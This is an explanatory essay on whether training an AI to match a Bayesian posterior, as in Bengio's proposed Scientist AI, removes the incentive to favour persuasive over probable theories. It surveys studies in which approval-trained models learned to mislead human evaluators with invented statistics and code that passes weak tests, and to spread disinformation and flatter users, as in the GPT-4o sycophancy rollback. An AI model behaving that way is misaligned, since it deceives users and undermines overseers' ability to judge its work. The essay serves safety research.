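# Does training an AI to match a Bayesian posterior remove its incentive to produce persuasive rather than probable theories?

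## The claim to be judged and the systems it is made for

Developers usually finish training an AI language model by having people rate its answers, then adjusting the model to give answers like those rated highly. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would instead be trained to propose explanations of data and estimate how probable they are. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, has worked on it since 2023, lately at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025. The training would reward probabilities that fit the evidence and give no credit for pleasing anyone. The system's designers conclude that it would have no incentive to prefer a persuasive theory to a probable one. That conclusion combines several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

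### Two explanations of the same readings

In an invented example, a town's water laboratory finds high lead readings at a dozen houses in one week. Perhaps somebody calibrated the instrument badly, or perhaps a factory upstream has been secretly dumping waste at night. Most people would rather read about the factory. Both explanations are theories in the sense used here, which is a statement or set of statements that would explain the observed data.

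Suppose that bad calibration happens in 2 weeks out of 100, and secret dumping in 2 weeks out of 10,000. These figures are the priors, the probability of each theory before anyone takes the readings into account. Suppose also that bad calibration would produce readings like these 30 percent of the time and dumping 60 percent of the time. Those are the likelihoods, the probability of the data if the theory is true. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of a theory after the data, as proportional to prior times likelihood:

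| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad calibration | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 | about 98% |
| Secret dumping | 0.0002 | 0.6 | 0.00012 | about 2% |

(The last column assumes that no other theory is possible.) Dumping explains the readings twice as well but is still fifty times less probable, because it was so improbable to begin with. People tend to overlook that initial improbability when a story fits the evidence well.

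Approval training rewards outputs that people rate highly; the best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If seven raters in ten prefer the dumping story, approval training pushes the system toward it, and the ratings set no limit on how often the system should produce that story. Raters who knew the base rates would push it the other way. So approval training follows the posterior only about as well as the raters do.

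Language models first learn to predict the next word of human text. A system with only that training would offer each theory roughly as often as people write it in similar contexts. For lead in the water supply, that frequency may have little to do with how often each theory is true.

Bengio favours the alternative, posterior-matching training. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the posterior. A system trained this way that generated theories about the readings would propose bad calibration in about 98 draws out of 100 and dumping in the other two. It would produce the vivid dumping theory at the rate the evidence supports, regardless of the appeal of a night-time cover-up.

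The posterior is easy to calculate for two theories, but nobody can calculate it exactly for every theory that anyone could write down. The proposals therefore rely on an amortized sampler, a network that takes substantial computation to train once but can then draw approximate posterior samples quickly. One such sampler is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to a given score. The sampler's target is this score, and therefore the distribution it learns to match.

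Finally, a persuasive theory is one that people accept more readily than its posterior probability warrants, such as one that leaves a reader 70 percent sure of the dumping. Persuasiveness in this sense depends on the theory, the evidence and the readers, so a true theory can be persuasive too, but the worry is about persuasive theories that are false.

### From a theory generator to a Predictor

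Bengio first made the proposal in May 2023 in *AI Scientists*, which described two neural networks. One, the AI Scientist, would generate theories from an approximation of the posterior. The other would learn from the AI Scientist to answer questions, in effect by averaging the theories' answers, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Bengio was concerned at the time with AI systems that have dangerous goals, and he said little about rhetoric. He argued that a network that only generates theories has no need to plan or act, so people could get much of the benefit of AI from it without first solving the problem of giving machines the right goals. He also held that larger networks and longer training would bring the answers closer to the Bayesian ones.

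A year later, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggested making the prior proportional to 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the length of the theory's description in some language. Every extra bit halves the prior, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable. This seems to count against elaborate stories, but how much depends on the language. Bengio noted that existing human theories would have short descriptions, since one can specify them by citing a paper or an encyclopedia entry.

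In the 2024 post, Bengio also acknowledged that the network could make errors, and he thought the serious danger was that it would miss a probable theory altogether. Checking the network's own samples will not reveal this error, because the network almost never samples a theory to which it assigns almost no probability.

The full research plan followed in February 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The plan makes the contrast with approval explicit by saying that the system should explain the world from observations, not act in it "to imitate or please humans". The system was meant to help scientists, check other AI systems, and help build more capable AI safely. Persuasion matters most in the scientific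 use, because people would read the theories and decide which to pursue, whereas a system that checks other AI systems mostly has to get a number right.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), published in June and revised in July, gives the most detailed version. Its central component is a Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. An Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might explain a query, much as a proof sketch might support a conjecture, and the Predictor estimates their probability.

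A guardrail decides whether to release an answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of a harm the designers have named, compared with staying silent. In LawZero's toy case, a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would. The estimated chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm is 30 percent, so the user gets a symbol that means "no prediction" instead.

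The argument relies heavily on two further requirements. Contextualization sorts the training data into factual statements and communication acts, which record that someone said something without asserting that it is true. Consequence-invariance requires that training not reward the model for the effects of its outputs. LawZero therefore states that the Predictor "never has any incentive" to produce outputs because humans want to hear them, whereas developers train today's assistants to please.

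In the early posts, from 2023, the network meant to match the posterior was the one that generated theories. In the 2026 design, the requirement that the loss be lowest at the posterior applies to the Predictor, which gives probabilities. The Explainer suggests what to consider, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as a device for saving computation, "not an independent source of truth". A claim that the system has no incentive to prefer a convincing theory should therefore specify which component it covers, because an argument that no incentive skews the Predictor's probabilities does not automatically cover the sentences that the Explainer writes.

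### What exists so far

The 2026 paper gives definitions, lists requirements and proves a bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor. The proof rests on conditions that the paper supports with informal arguments and describes as still to be tested.

Much of the proposed system is only a specification. Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. They also state the property that the training objective must have without settling on one objective. Samplers that approximate a posterior do exist on a small scale. In 2024, Bengio cited his group's networks that generate graphs of cause and effect, but these are far from generating theories about the whole world in English.

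In an 80,000 Hours interview from before the 2026 paper came out, *Yoshua Bengio on making AI honest and safe*, Bengio described two kinds of experiment that could come next. One would train small models from scratch, with fewer than ten billion weights (the adjustable numbers in a network), and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would take a large existing model, preferably one that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and continue its training with the new objective and the reformatted data. This would be cheaper and produce a more capable model, but Bengio said it loses the mathematical guarantee. Consistent with this, the Predictor in the 2026 paper does not start from a pre-trained language model. The choice of route matters from the start when judging a prototype, because a fine-tuned model keeps whatever it picked up from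 imitating people.

In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources that it called essential to training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and that their first use will be as the guardrail. The papers listed on LawZero's *Research* page include an experiment on existing language models, but no trained Predictor. Nobody outside LawZero can yet measure how often a Scientist AI produces theories that are persuasive but wrong, so the claim has to be judged from the design and from experiments with related systems.

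### What "honest" means here

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest in a technical sense, meaning that it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic. Calibrated ordinarily means that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements it gives a 70 percent probability turn out to be true. Non-strategic means that the prior, the data and the class of models determine its answers, and preferences about the effects of those answers play no part.

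Such a system can still be wrong, and its designers say so. The posterior itself may be mistaken if the prior is bad, the data are thin or the model class leaves out the truth. The network may also fail to reach the posterior for lack of computing power. (There is some strain in the definition here, since a posterior from a bad prior need not be calibrated against the world. What it does guarantee is that the answer follows from the inputs.)

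In the example of the lead readings, suppose the system starts with a prior for secret dumping of 0.02 instead of 0.0002, which is a hundred times too high. The product of prior and likelihood for dumping becomes 0.012, against 0.006 for bad calibration, and the posterior for dumping rises from about 2 percent to 67 percent. A sampler that matched this posterior perfectly would produce the cover-up story in about two draws out of three. Nobody rewarded the sampler for drama, it has no strategy, and it is honest by the definition above, but the town would still be reading a vivid and probably false theory.

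### Three different claims

"It has no incentive to persuade" can mean at least three things, and a good argument for one may barely support the others.

The claim that training gives no reward for persuading is about the training process, so an outsider with access can check it by reading the loss, the rule that updates the network and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. Bengio and colleagues require that none of these reward a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. If a developer follows the specification, the claim is nearly true by construction, and no one can make the same claim about approval training.

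A trained network could favor persuasive theories even if training never rewarded persuasion. It might have learned to do so from human writing, in which good stories get more space, or its errors might happen to lean that way. Showing that training doesn't reward persuasion therefore doesn't show that the network has no tendency to persuade. Bengio and colleagues recognize this gap. After ruling out explicit signals, they ask whether that is enough, and their safety theorem tries to bound what might still arise by accident.

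The theorem covers only specified harms that take many coordinated errors to bring about, such as a system's escape from human oversight. It leaves out uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. A mild general bias toward good stories fits neither category well, because it is a pattern but need not add up to any harm the designers have specified. The theorem could therefore hold while the network kept giving the factory theory too high a probability.

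The claim that people end up reading no persuasive errors is about the whole arrangement, including the readers. Even a perfect sampler could fail to meet it. If the sampler is asked for ten theories about the lead readings, there is about an 18 percent chance that secret dumping is among them. If an official then forwards the most striking of the ten, the town hears about the factory even though the network sampled correctly. LawZero's sentence about incentives does not cover this case, but a health department that acts on such theories cares mainly about what its staff end up believing.

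All this suggests an order for checking a given system. The first step is to establish how strongly approval training pushes a system toward convincing but wrong answers, since a new method only has to be compared with what people use now. The second is to identify the sampler's exact target, which determines whether the claim about reward holds. The third is to check what the system takes from human-written claims, and whether developers also learned the prior and the likelihood from human writing. The fourth is to check whether the displayed explanation reflects the probability behind it, and then what happens when people choose among several explanations. The last step is to test the trained sampler directly, which can catch errors that no reading of the design would reveal. For Scientist AI, these tests will have to wait until a sampler exists.

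## Measure the pressure that approval training creates

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave two small language models approval training and used tasks with known right answers to check whether the models became more correct or only more convincing.

One task was reading comprehension. The model got a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), along with two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. The other task was programming. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

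People are too slow and expensive to rate every output during training, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict their ratings. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading questions. One learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments on the same task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' replies. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude substitute correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.59 versus 0.63).

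People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
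|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column, the false-positive rate, covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

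The errors had also become harder to spot. Before training, the model's arguments often contradicted themselves or cited invented evidence unrelated to its answer. After training, they were consistent and cited invented statistics that evaluators believed. Its programs became harder to read, yet they passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. An evaluator accepted one program that passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent.

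In an appendix, Wen and colleagues replaced the approval reward with true correctness and asked people to judge 160 of the questions again. This time correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less. So most of the effect came from rewarding approval, and reinforcement learning does not by itself teach a model to mislead.

The control has two limits as evidence for posterior matching. First, it needed an answer key, which nobody has for open scientific questions. Second, in the reading task it removed the approval reward and rewarded only the choice of answer, so the model had no reason to write better explanations. Its arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often marked "unsure".

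### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, casts serious doubt on the reading results. The three examined the experiment's code and found that the reward model never saw the story and the language model saw only about the first 482 tokens. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that excerpt too short to settle the answer. If the language model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognize it, the language model can raise its score only by arguing better. When the critics reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

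They then gave both networks the full story, switched to a newer model that could read texts that long, and prompted it to reason before answering. Approval training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they restored the truncation but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. The programming result looks sturdier. The code also cut off about 30 percent of the programming problems, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that effect. The same post carries a reply from the original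 team, who say that hiding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because real raters have no time to check long texts either. (Their paper doesn't mention this.)

The control removed the approval reward but, as far as Wen and colleagues describe it, kept the shortened stories, and the model misled people far less. The critics kept the approval reward but restored the full stories, and the model got better at the task. Across the two experiments, the large effect appeared when the reward favored approval and the truth was also unavailable.

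That combination would be strange in a reading test, but it is common in science. Someone who rates two theories about the lead readings usually can't look up the answer. The original setup, whether or not it contained a bug, may therefore be closer to theory generation than the repaired one. This is only an argument by analogy, but it is a reason not to discard the 2024 result altogether.

### Training on an audience's reaction

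A model can be trained on approval without reinforcement learning. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion weights, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions at a time, and another language model chose between them while playing 20 readers with different personas. The model then learned to imitate the version that most readers preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

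The headline figures are relative changes in small rates. Under the second method, disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of Qwen's social media posts, a relative increase of 188.6 percent. Under the same training, it fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent of Llama's posts. Disinformation in campaign statements rose by about 1.5 percentage points for both models. Harmful content of some kind increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

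In one of those nine cases, training on preferred pitches raised Qwen's rate of misleading ones from 0.91 to 1.43 percent but barely improved its success with readers, so the change is hard to explain as learned persuasion. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. For anyone inspecting a system, the training method matters more than the exact rates. The basic loss was ordinary imitation, and approval affected training through the choice of examples, so someone who read only the loss function would have missed it.

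Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, with real people and direct training for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale and rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using an AI fact-checker whose verdicts they compared with those of professionals. They also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. With Llama models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

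They also tried imitation, training the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Persuasion did not rise significantly, and accuracy improved by 4.89 points. This does not establish that imitating rhetoric is harmless, because language models had written the persuasive side of those conversations.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose, and this seems to have been a by-product of how the models persuaded people. They did it mainly by making many checkable claims, and as they made more claims, a larger share were wrong. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

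Each added claim makes a theory less probable as a whole. If a theory contains 20 independent claims and each is 95 percent likely, the chance that all are true is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. An audience that rewards detail therefore rewards theories that are less likely to be true, even if it doesn't prefer falsehoods. A system that matched the posterior over whole theories would automatically lower a theory's probability for each added claim.

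### Agreeing with the user

Research on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, gives a more mixed picture of its causes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the one usually suspected. If raters tend to prefer replies that match the user's premise, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training against that reward model can then increase agreement with false premises.

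Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured raters' preference for agreement in three collections of human ratings. They took the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in a set from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. The preference evidently varies, and a developer can reduce it by changing who rates and how.

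The same team tested whether training amplifies such a signal. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge, whose scoring rules either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rule favored replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the models whose rules stressed the value agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of test cases, compared with 36.93 percent for the others. The researchers chose these values because they expected this effect, so the gap of about three points is probably larger than a typical rule would produce. But the gap had grown from 0.34 points at step 10 and was still widening when training stopped.

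Most of the inappropriate agreement appeared regardless of which rules the judge used. The starting model had already been through its developer's post-training, so earlier approval training may account for some of that agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished assistants, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, both since superseded. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent across the 14. Putting a short profile of the user before the question raised the average rate by 6.97 points. The lowest rate suggests that developers can nearly eliminate the fault without posterior matching, at least on this test, so a new method should have to beat the best of these assistants, not just their average.

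*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of open models from successive stages of training. The base models had only learned to predict text. Later versions had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, and some had also been trained on preferences. The researchers put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far the claim shifted the model's log-odds toward B.

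When a speaker says B, Bayes' rule adds log(p/q) to the log odds that B is right, where p is the probability that the speaker would say B if it were right and q is the probability that they would say it if it were wrong. So an expert should move the answer a lot, and someone who merely mentions B shouldn't move it at all.

The base models correctly gave a professor more weight than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. But the sentence "One of the listed options is B" also moved them toward B, between half as far and just as far as the professor's statement did. These models had not yet been rewarded for approval, so a developer can't remove this fault by leaving that reward out.

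The tendency to give in to pushback in conversation had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so a developer who dropped only the preference stage would keep at least part of it. In Tülu-3, it was worst after supervised fine-tuning and preference training then reduced it, whereas in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. The experiment reads only a single-letter answer, so it doesn't show how models behave when they reason first.

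### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem with a product that it said 500 million people used each week. It released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to too much attention to short-term feedback.

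The company called its diagnosis an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and published no figures for their separate effects. The case therefore supports the direction of the effect but is little help in estimating its size.

User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the new version. The standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. A company could make the same mistake with a model never trained on an approval reward, by releasing whichever version users liked best. Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent this too, because it covers the choice of which version to keep.

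### Three causes of convincing errors

A model may give convincing wrong answers because training rewarded approval, because it imitates persuasive human text, or because it can't find the right answer. Dropping the approval reward removes only the first cause. Bengio and colleagues propose contextualization to address the second. They suspect that models pick up human drives by imitating human writing, and that approval training then makes this worse.

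Developers with access to a system can separate the causes of convincing errors by changing one thing at a time. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of the approval reward is to train two copies of the same network with the same data and inputs, changing only what training rewards. To measure the effect of imitation, developers can run the same tests on the network before it has received any reward. To check for inability, they can supply missing information or more computing power and see whether the convincing errors become rarer. Comparing a finished Scientist AI with a commercial assistant would mix up all three causes.

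A network may be unable to answer the reading questions because it lacks information or because it lacks ability. If it has seen only the opening of the story, it should give each answer to many of the questions a probability near one half. Posterior-matching training rewards this, so it should do better than approval training, even though it can't supply the missing pages. But a network may have the whole story and still be too weak to work out what follows from it. In that case, removing the approval reward doesn't determine which way its errors lean.

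## Write down exactly what the sampler is rewarded for

To check whether a system has dropped the approval reward, an evaluator has to see what its developers replaced it with. For a sampler, the replacement is the score R(x) given to a finished theory x. Calling the system "Bayesian" or naming its training algorithm doesn't specify what R contains.

### How a GFlowNet builds a theory

Suppose most of the fish in a lake die within a week. Theory A is that hot weather left too little oxygen in the water. Theory B is that fertilizer from nearby farms fed a bloom of toxic algae. Theory C is that a dismissed worker poisoned the lake and his former employer covered it up. Given all the evidence, their posteriors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

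A GFlowNet starts with an empty theory and adds one statement at a time until it stops. At each point it assigns a probability, called a forward probability, to every available next step. Multiplying the forward probabilities of the steps along a path τ, from the empty theory to the finished one, gives P_F(τ), the probability that the network takes that path.

Several paths can end at the same theory. If theory A consists of two statements, that the week was hot and that warm water holds less oxygen, the network can add them in either order. The probability of A is the sum of the two paths' probabilities. A theory of ten statements can be reached by 3,628,800 paths, far too many to sum over during training. Backward probabilities avoid this sum by giving each path τ a share, P_B(τ | x), of theory x's score. The shares of all paths to x add up to 1. The simplest choice for theory A is to give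 each path a share of one half.

The remaining term is the normalizing constant Z, the total of R over all possible theories. Nobody can calculate that total directly, so the sampler learns Z during training along with its other parameters.

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, combined these quantities into a loss. (The Bengio named here is Emmanuel, though Yoshua Bengio is also a co-author.) For a path τ that ends at theory x, it is

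loss(τ) = ( ln [ Z · P_F(τ) / ( R(x) · P_B(τ | x) ) ] )²

The top of the fraction is the amount the network currently sends along the path, and the bottom is the amount it should send given the score. If they are equal, the fraction is 1, so its logarithm and the loss are both 0. Squaring the logarithm makes the loss positive whether the network sends too much or too little.

If the loss is zero on every path, the network samples theories in proportion to R. Zero loss means that Z · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x) for every path τ that ends at x. When we sum both sides over all the paths that end at x, the left side becomes Z times the probability that the network produces x, and the right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities add up to 1. The network therefore produces x with probability R(x)/Z. Since these probabilities add up to 1 over all theories, Z equals the total of R.

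Leaving out the backward probabilities would favor elaborate theories. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) recounts an early finding that a simpler method, which scores only the finished object, produces each object in proportion to R times the number of paths that lead to it. Suppose that theories A and B have two statements each and the poisoning theory has four. Their statements can then be added in 2, 2 and 24 possible orders, respectively, and the simpler method would produce the poisoning theory 57 percent of the time. The error would come entirely from counting these orders, without any reward for drama or detail.

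Text written from left to right has only one path per string, so P_B is always 1 and this problem doesn't arise. A related problem can remain, because a theory that can be worded in many ways may receive probability for each wording unless the score corrects for this.

### One loss calculation and six outcomes

Let R be 6 for theory A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so Z is 10. (Any multiple of the posterior would do, since only the proportions matter.) Suppose a half-trained sampler gives A 50 percent, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and each theory has a single path. The fraction for C is 10 × 0.2 / 1 = 2, so the loss is (ln 2)², or about 0.48. For A, the fraction is 10 × 0.5 / 6, or about 0.83, and the loss is about 0.03. For B, the loss is zero. Training would therefore lower the probability of C and raise that of A.

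Suppose that 30 percent of readers accept theory A, 40 percent accept B and 90 percent accept C. The loss calculation uses none of these numbers. If every reader rejected C, the poisoning theory, its loss would still be 0.48. In this sense, posterior-matching training gives no reward for persuasion.

Other kinds of training do use the approval scores. The table shows how often each theory would appear if training reached its optimum:

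| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize approval | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| RLHF with a penalty for leaving the posterior, strength 0.2 | 19% | 16% | 65% |
| GFlowNet with approval as its score | 19% | 25% | 56% |
| Imitate posterior samples that readers accepted | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| GFlowNet with the posterior as its score | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and ln R as its reward | 60% | 30% | 10% |

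Maximizing approval always produces the poisoning theory, because giving any probability to A or B lowers average approval. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that poor exploration does not cause it.

Developers who use RLHF usually prevent the collapse with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximizes average approval minus β times the divergence from a reference distribution, where β is the strength of the penalty. As Korbak and colleagues show, the optimum gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(approval/β). With β at 0.2, the three products are:

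- A: 0.6 × e^1.5 ≈ 2.69
- B: 0.3 × e^2 ≈ 2.22
- C: 0.1 × e^4.5 ≈ 9.00

They add up to 13.91, and C's share is 65 percent. This calculation favors RLHF because it uses the exact posterior as the reference. In practice, the reference is the language model before this stage of training.

Strengthening the penalty lowers C gradually, to 16 percent at β = 1 and 11 percent at β = 5, but no finite penalty brings it down to 10 percent. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, C rises to 97 percent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that an explicit penalty often differs little in practice from stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

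The fourth row of the table shows a milder version of what El and Zou did when they trained models to imitate the texts that simulated readers preferred. Someone draws theories from the correct posterior, keeps only those a reader accepts, and trains a network to imitate them. The poisoning theory's share more than doubles, even though the original samples were drawn correctly and the loss is ordinary imitation.

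### Approval in the place of evidence

The formula for the RLHF optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference distribution as the prior and exp(approval/β) as the likelihood. In the lake example, the approval gap between C and A is 0.6, and e^(0.6/0.2) is about 20. RLHF therefore shifts the odds as if someone had found new evidence that was 20 times more probable under the poisoning theory than under the hot-weather theory. Nobody has found such evidence, and the shift comes only from readers liking the poisoning theory more.

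So a developer who says a system "approximates a Bayesian posterior" might be accurately describing RLHF. The description is uninformative until the developer specifies the prior and the likelihood.

Ratings can be evidence, and posterior matching can use them as it would any other speaker's claim. If 90 percent of readers would accept the poisoning theory whether or not anyone had poisoned the lake, their approval leaves the posterior at 10 percent. Suppose instead the rater is a toxicologist who would accept the theory 90 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false. Her acceptance triples the odds, and the posterior rises to 25 percent. The rater's reliability determines the size of this change, whereas in RLHF the developer sets it by choosing β.

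Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from training a network to match it, a distinction that applies well beyond RLHF. Either step can fail without the other. If the target depends partly on approval, matching it more closely makes the result worse. For example, a sampler with the RLHF target that still gave the poisoning theory a 30 percent probability would move toward 65 percent with more training.

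### Changing the score and keeping the algorithm

Researchers have already trained GFlowNets on human approval. In *GFlowNets with Human Feedback*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2023) aimed for a policy "strictly proportional to human ratings". They tested it on a simulated robot that moves across a plane toward two goals. The ratings had five grades, based on how close the robot ended up to a goal. The GFlowNet learned to reach both goals, while the RLHF methods in the comparison found only one.

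They then added a false high rating at a spot between the goals. The RLHF methods tended to go there, but the GFlowNet still found the real goals. Sampling in proportion to a score limits the effect of one mistaken rating, which gets only its own share of the probability. It helps much less when most readers make the same mistake. In the lake example, switching from maximizing approval to sampling in proportion to it reduces the probability of the poisoning theory from 100 to 56 percent, which is still more than five times its posterior.

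Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) came closer to commercial practice in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*. For one task, they trained a language model to write short summaries of Reddit posts, using a reward model learned from human preferences. They set the GFlowNet score to the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β), which is exactly the RLHF target, and trained with the trajectory-balance loss. With this score, the three lake theories would get R values of 2.69, 2.22 and 9.00, and a model with zero loss would produce the poisoning theory 65 percent of the time. Yoshua Bengio is a co-author, which isn't inconsistent, since trajectory balance is a general tool for matching a score and the purpose here was faster preference training. But finding trajectory balance in a system's code doesn't show whether the system has an incentive to persuade.

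The reverse also holds, as the last row of the table shows. Tiapkin and colleagues proved that a GFlowNet with fixed backward probabilities has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are. The reward for finishing a theory is ln R, and the reward for each earlier step is the logarithm of its backward probability. In the lake example with a single path per theory, the rewards are ln 6, ln 3 and ln 1, or 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Always choosing A earns 1.79 and no entropy bonus. Choosing the theories 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time earns an average reward of 1.40 plus an entropy bonus of 0.90, for a total of 2.30, the highest possible. Reinforcement learning with this reward therefore favors the poisoning theory no more than GFlowNet training does.

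The two methods also make similar updates. Whitammer and colleagues showed that when a GFlowNet trains on its own samples with fixed backward probabilities, its average update points in the same direction as one that reduces a KL divergence from the target. Tiapkin and colleagues identify this update with a standard reinforcement-learning update. But the equivalence needs the entropy bonus. Without it, reinforcement learning would pick A every time, and *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) notes that the regularized objective differs from the standard one.

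The safety argument therefore depends on the target. Removing approval from R removes the incentive to persuade, while the matching algorithm only makes the sampler faithful to whatever R contains.

With trajectory balance, unlike imitation, developers can choose training examples by almost any rule without changing the optimum, as long as every path keeps some chance of selection. Bartoldson and colleagues used this freedom to train partly on answers with high rewards. In imitation, the selected examples are themselves the target, which is why filtering by approval raised the poisoning theory to 23 percent. So if an evaluator finds that approval influenced the choice of training examples, that choice has changed the target for a network that learns by imitation. For a network that learns by trajectory balance, it affects only which errors training corrects soonest.

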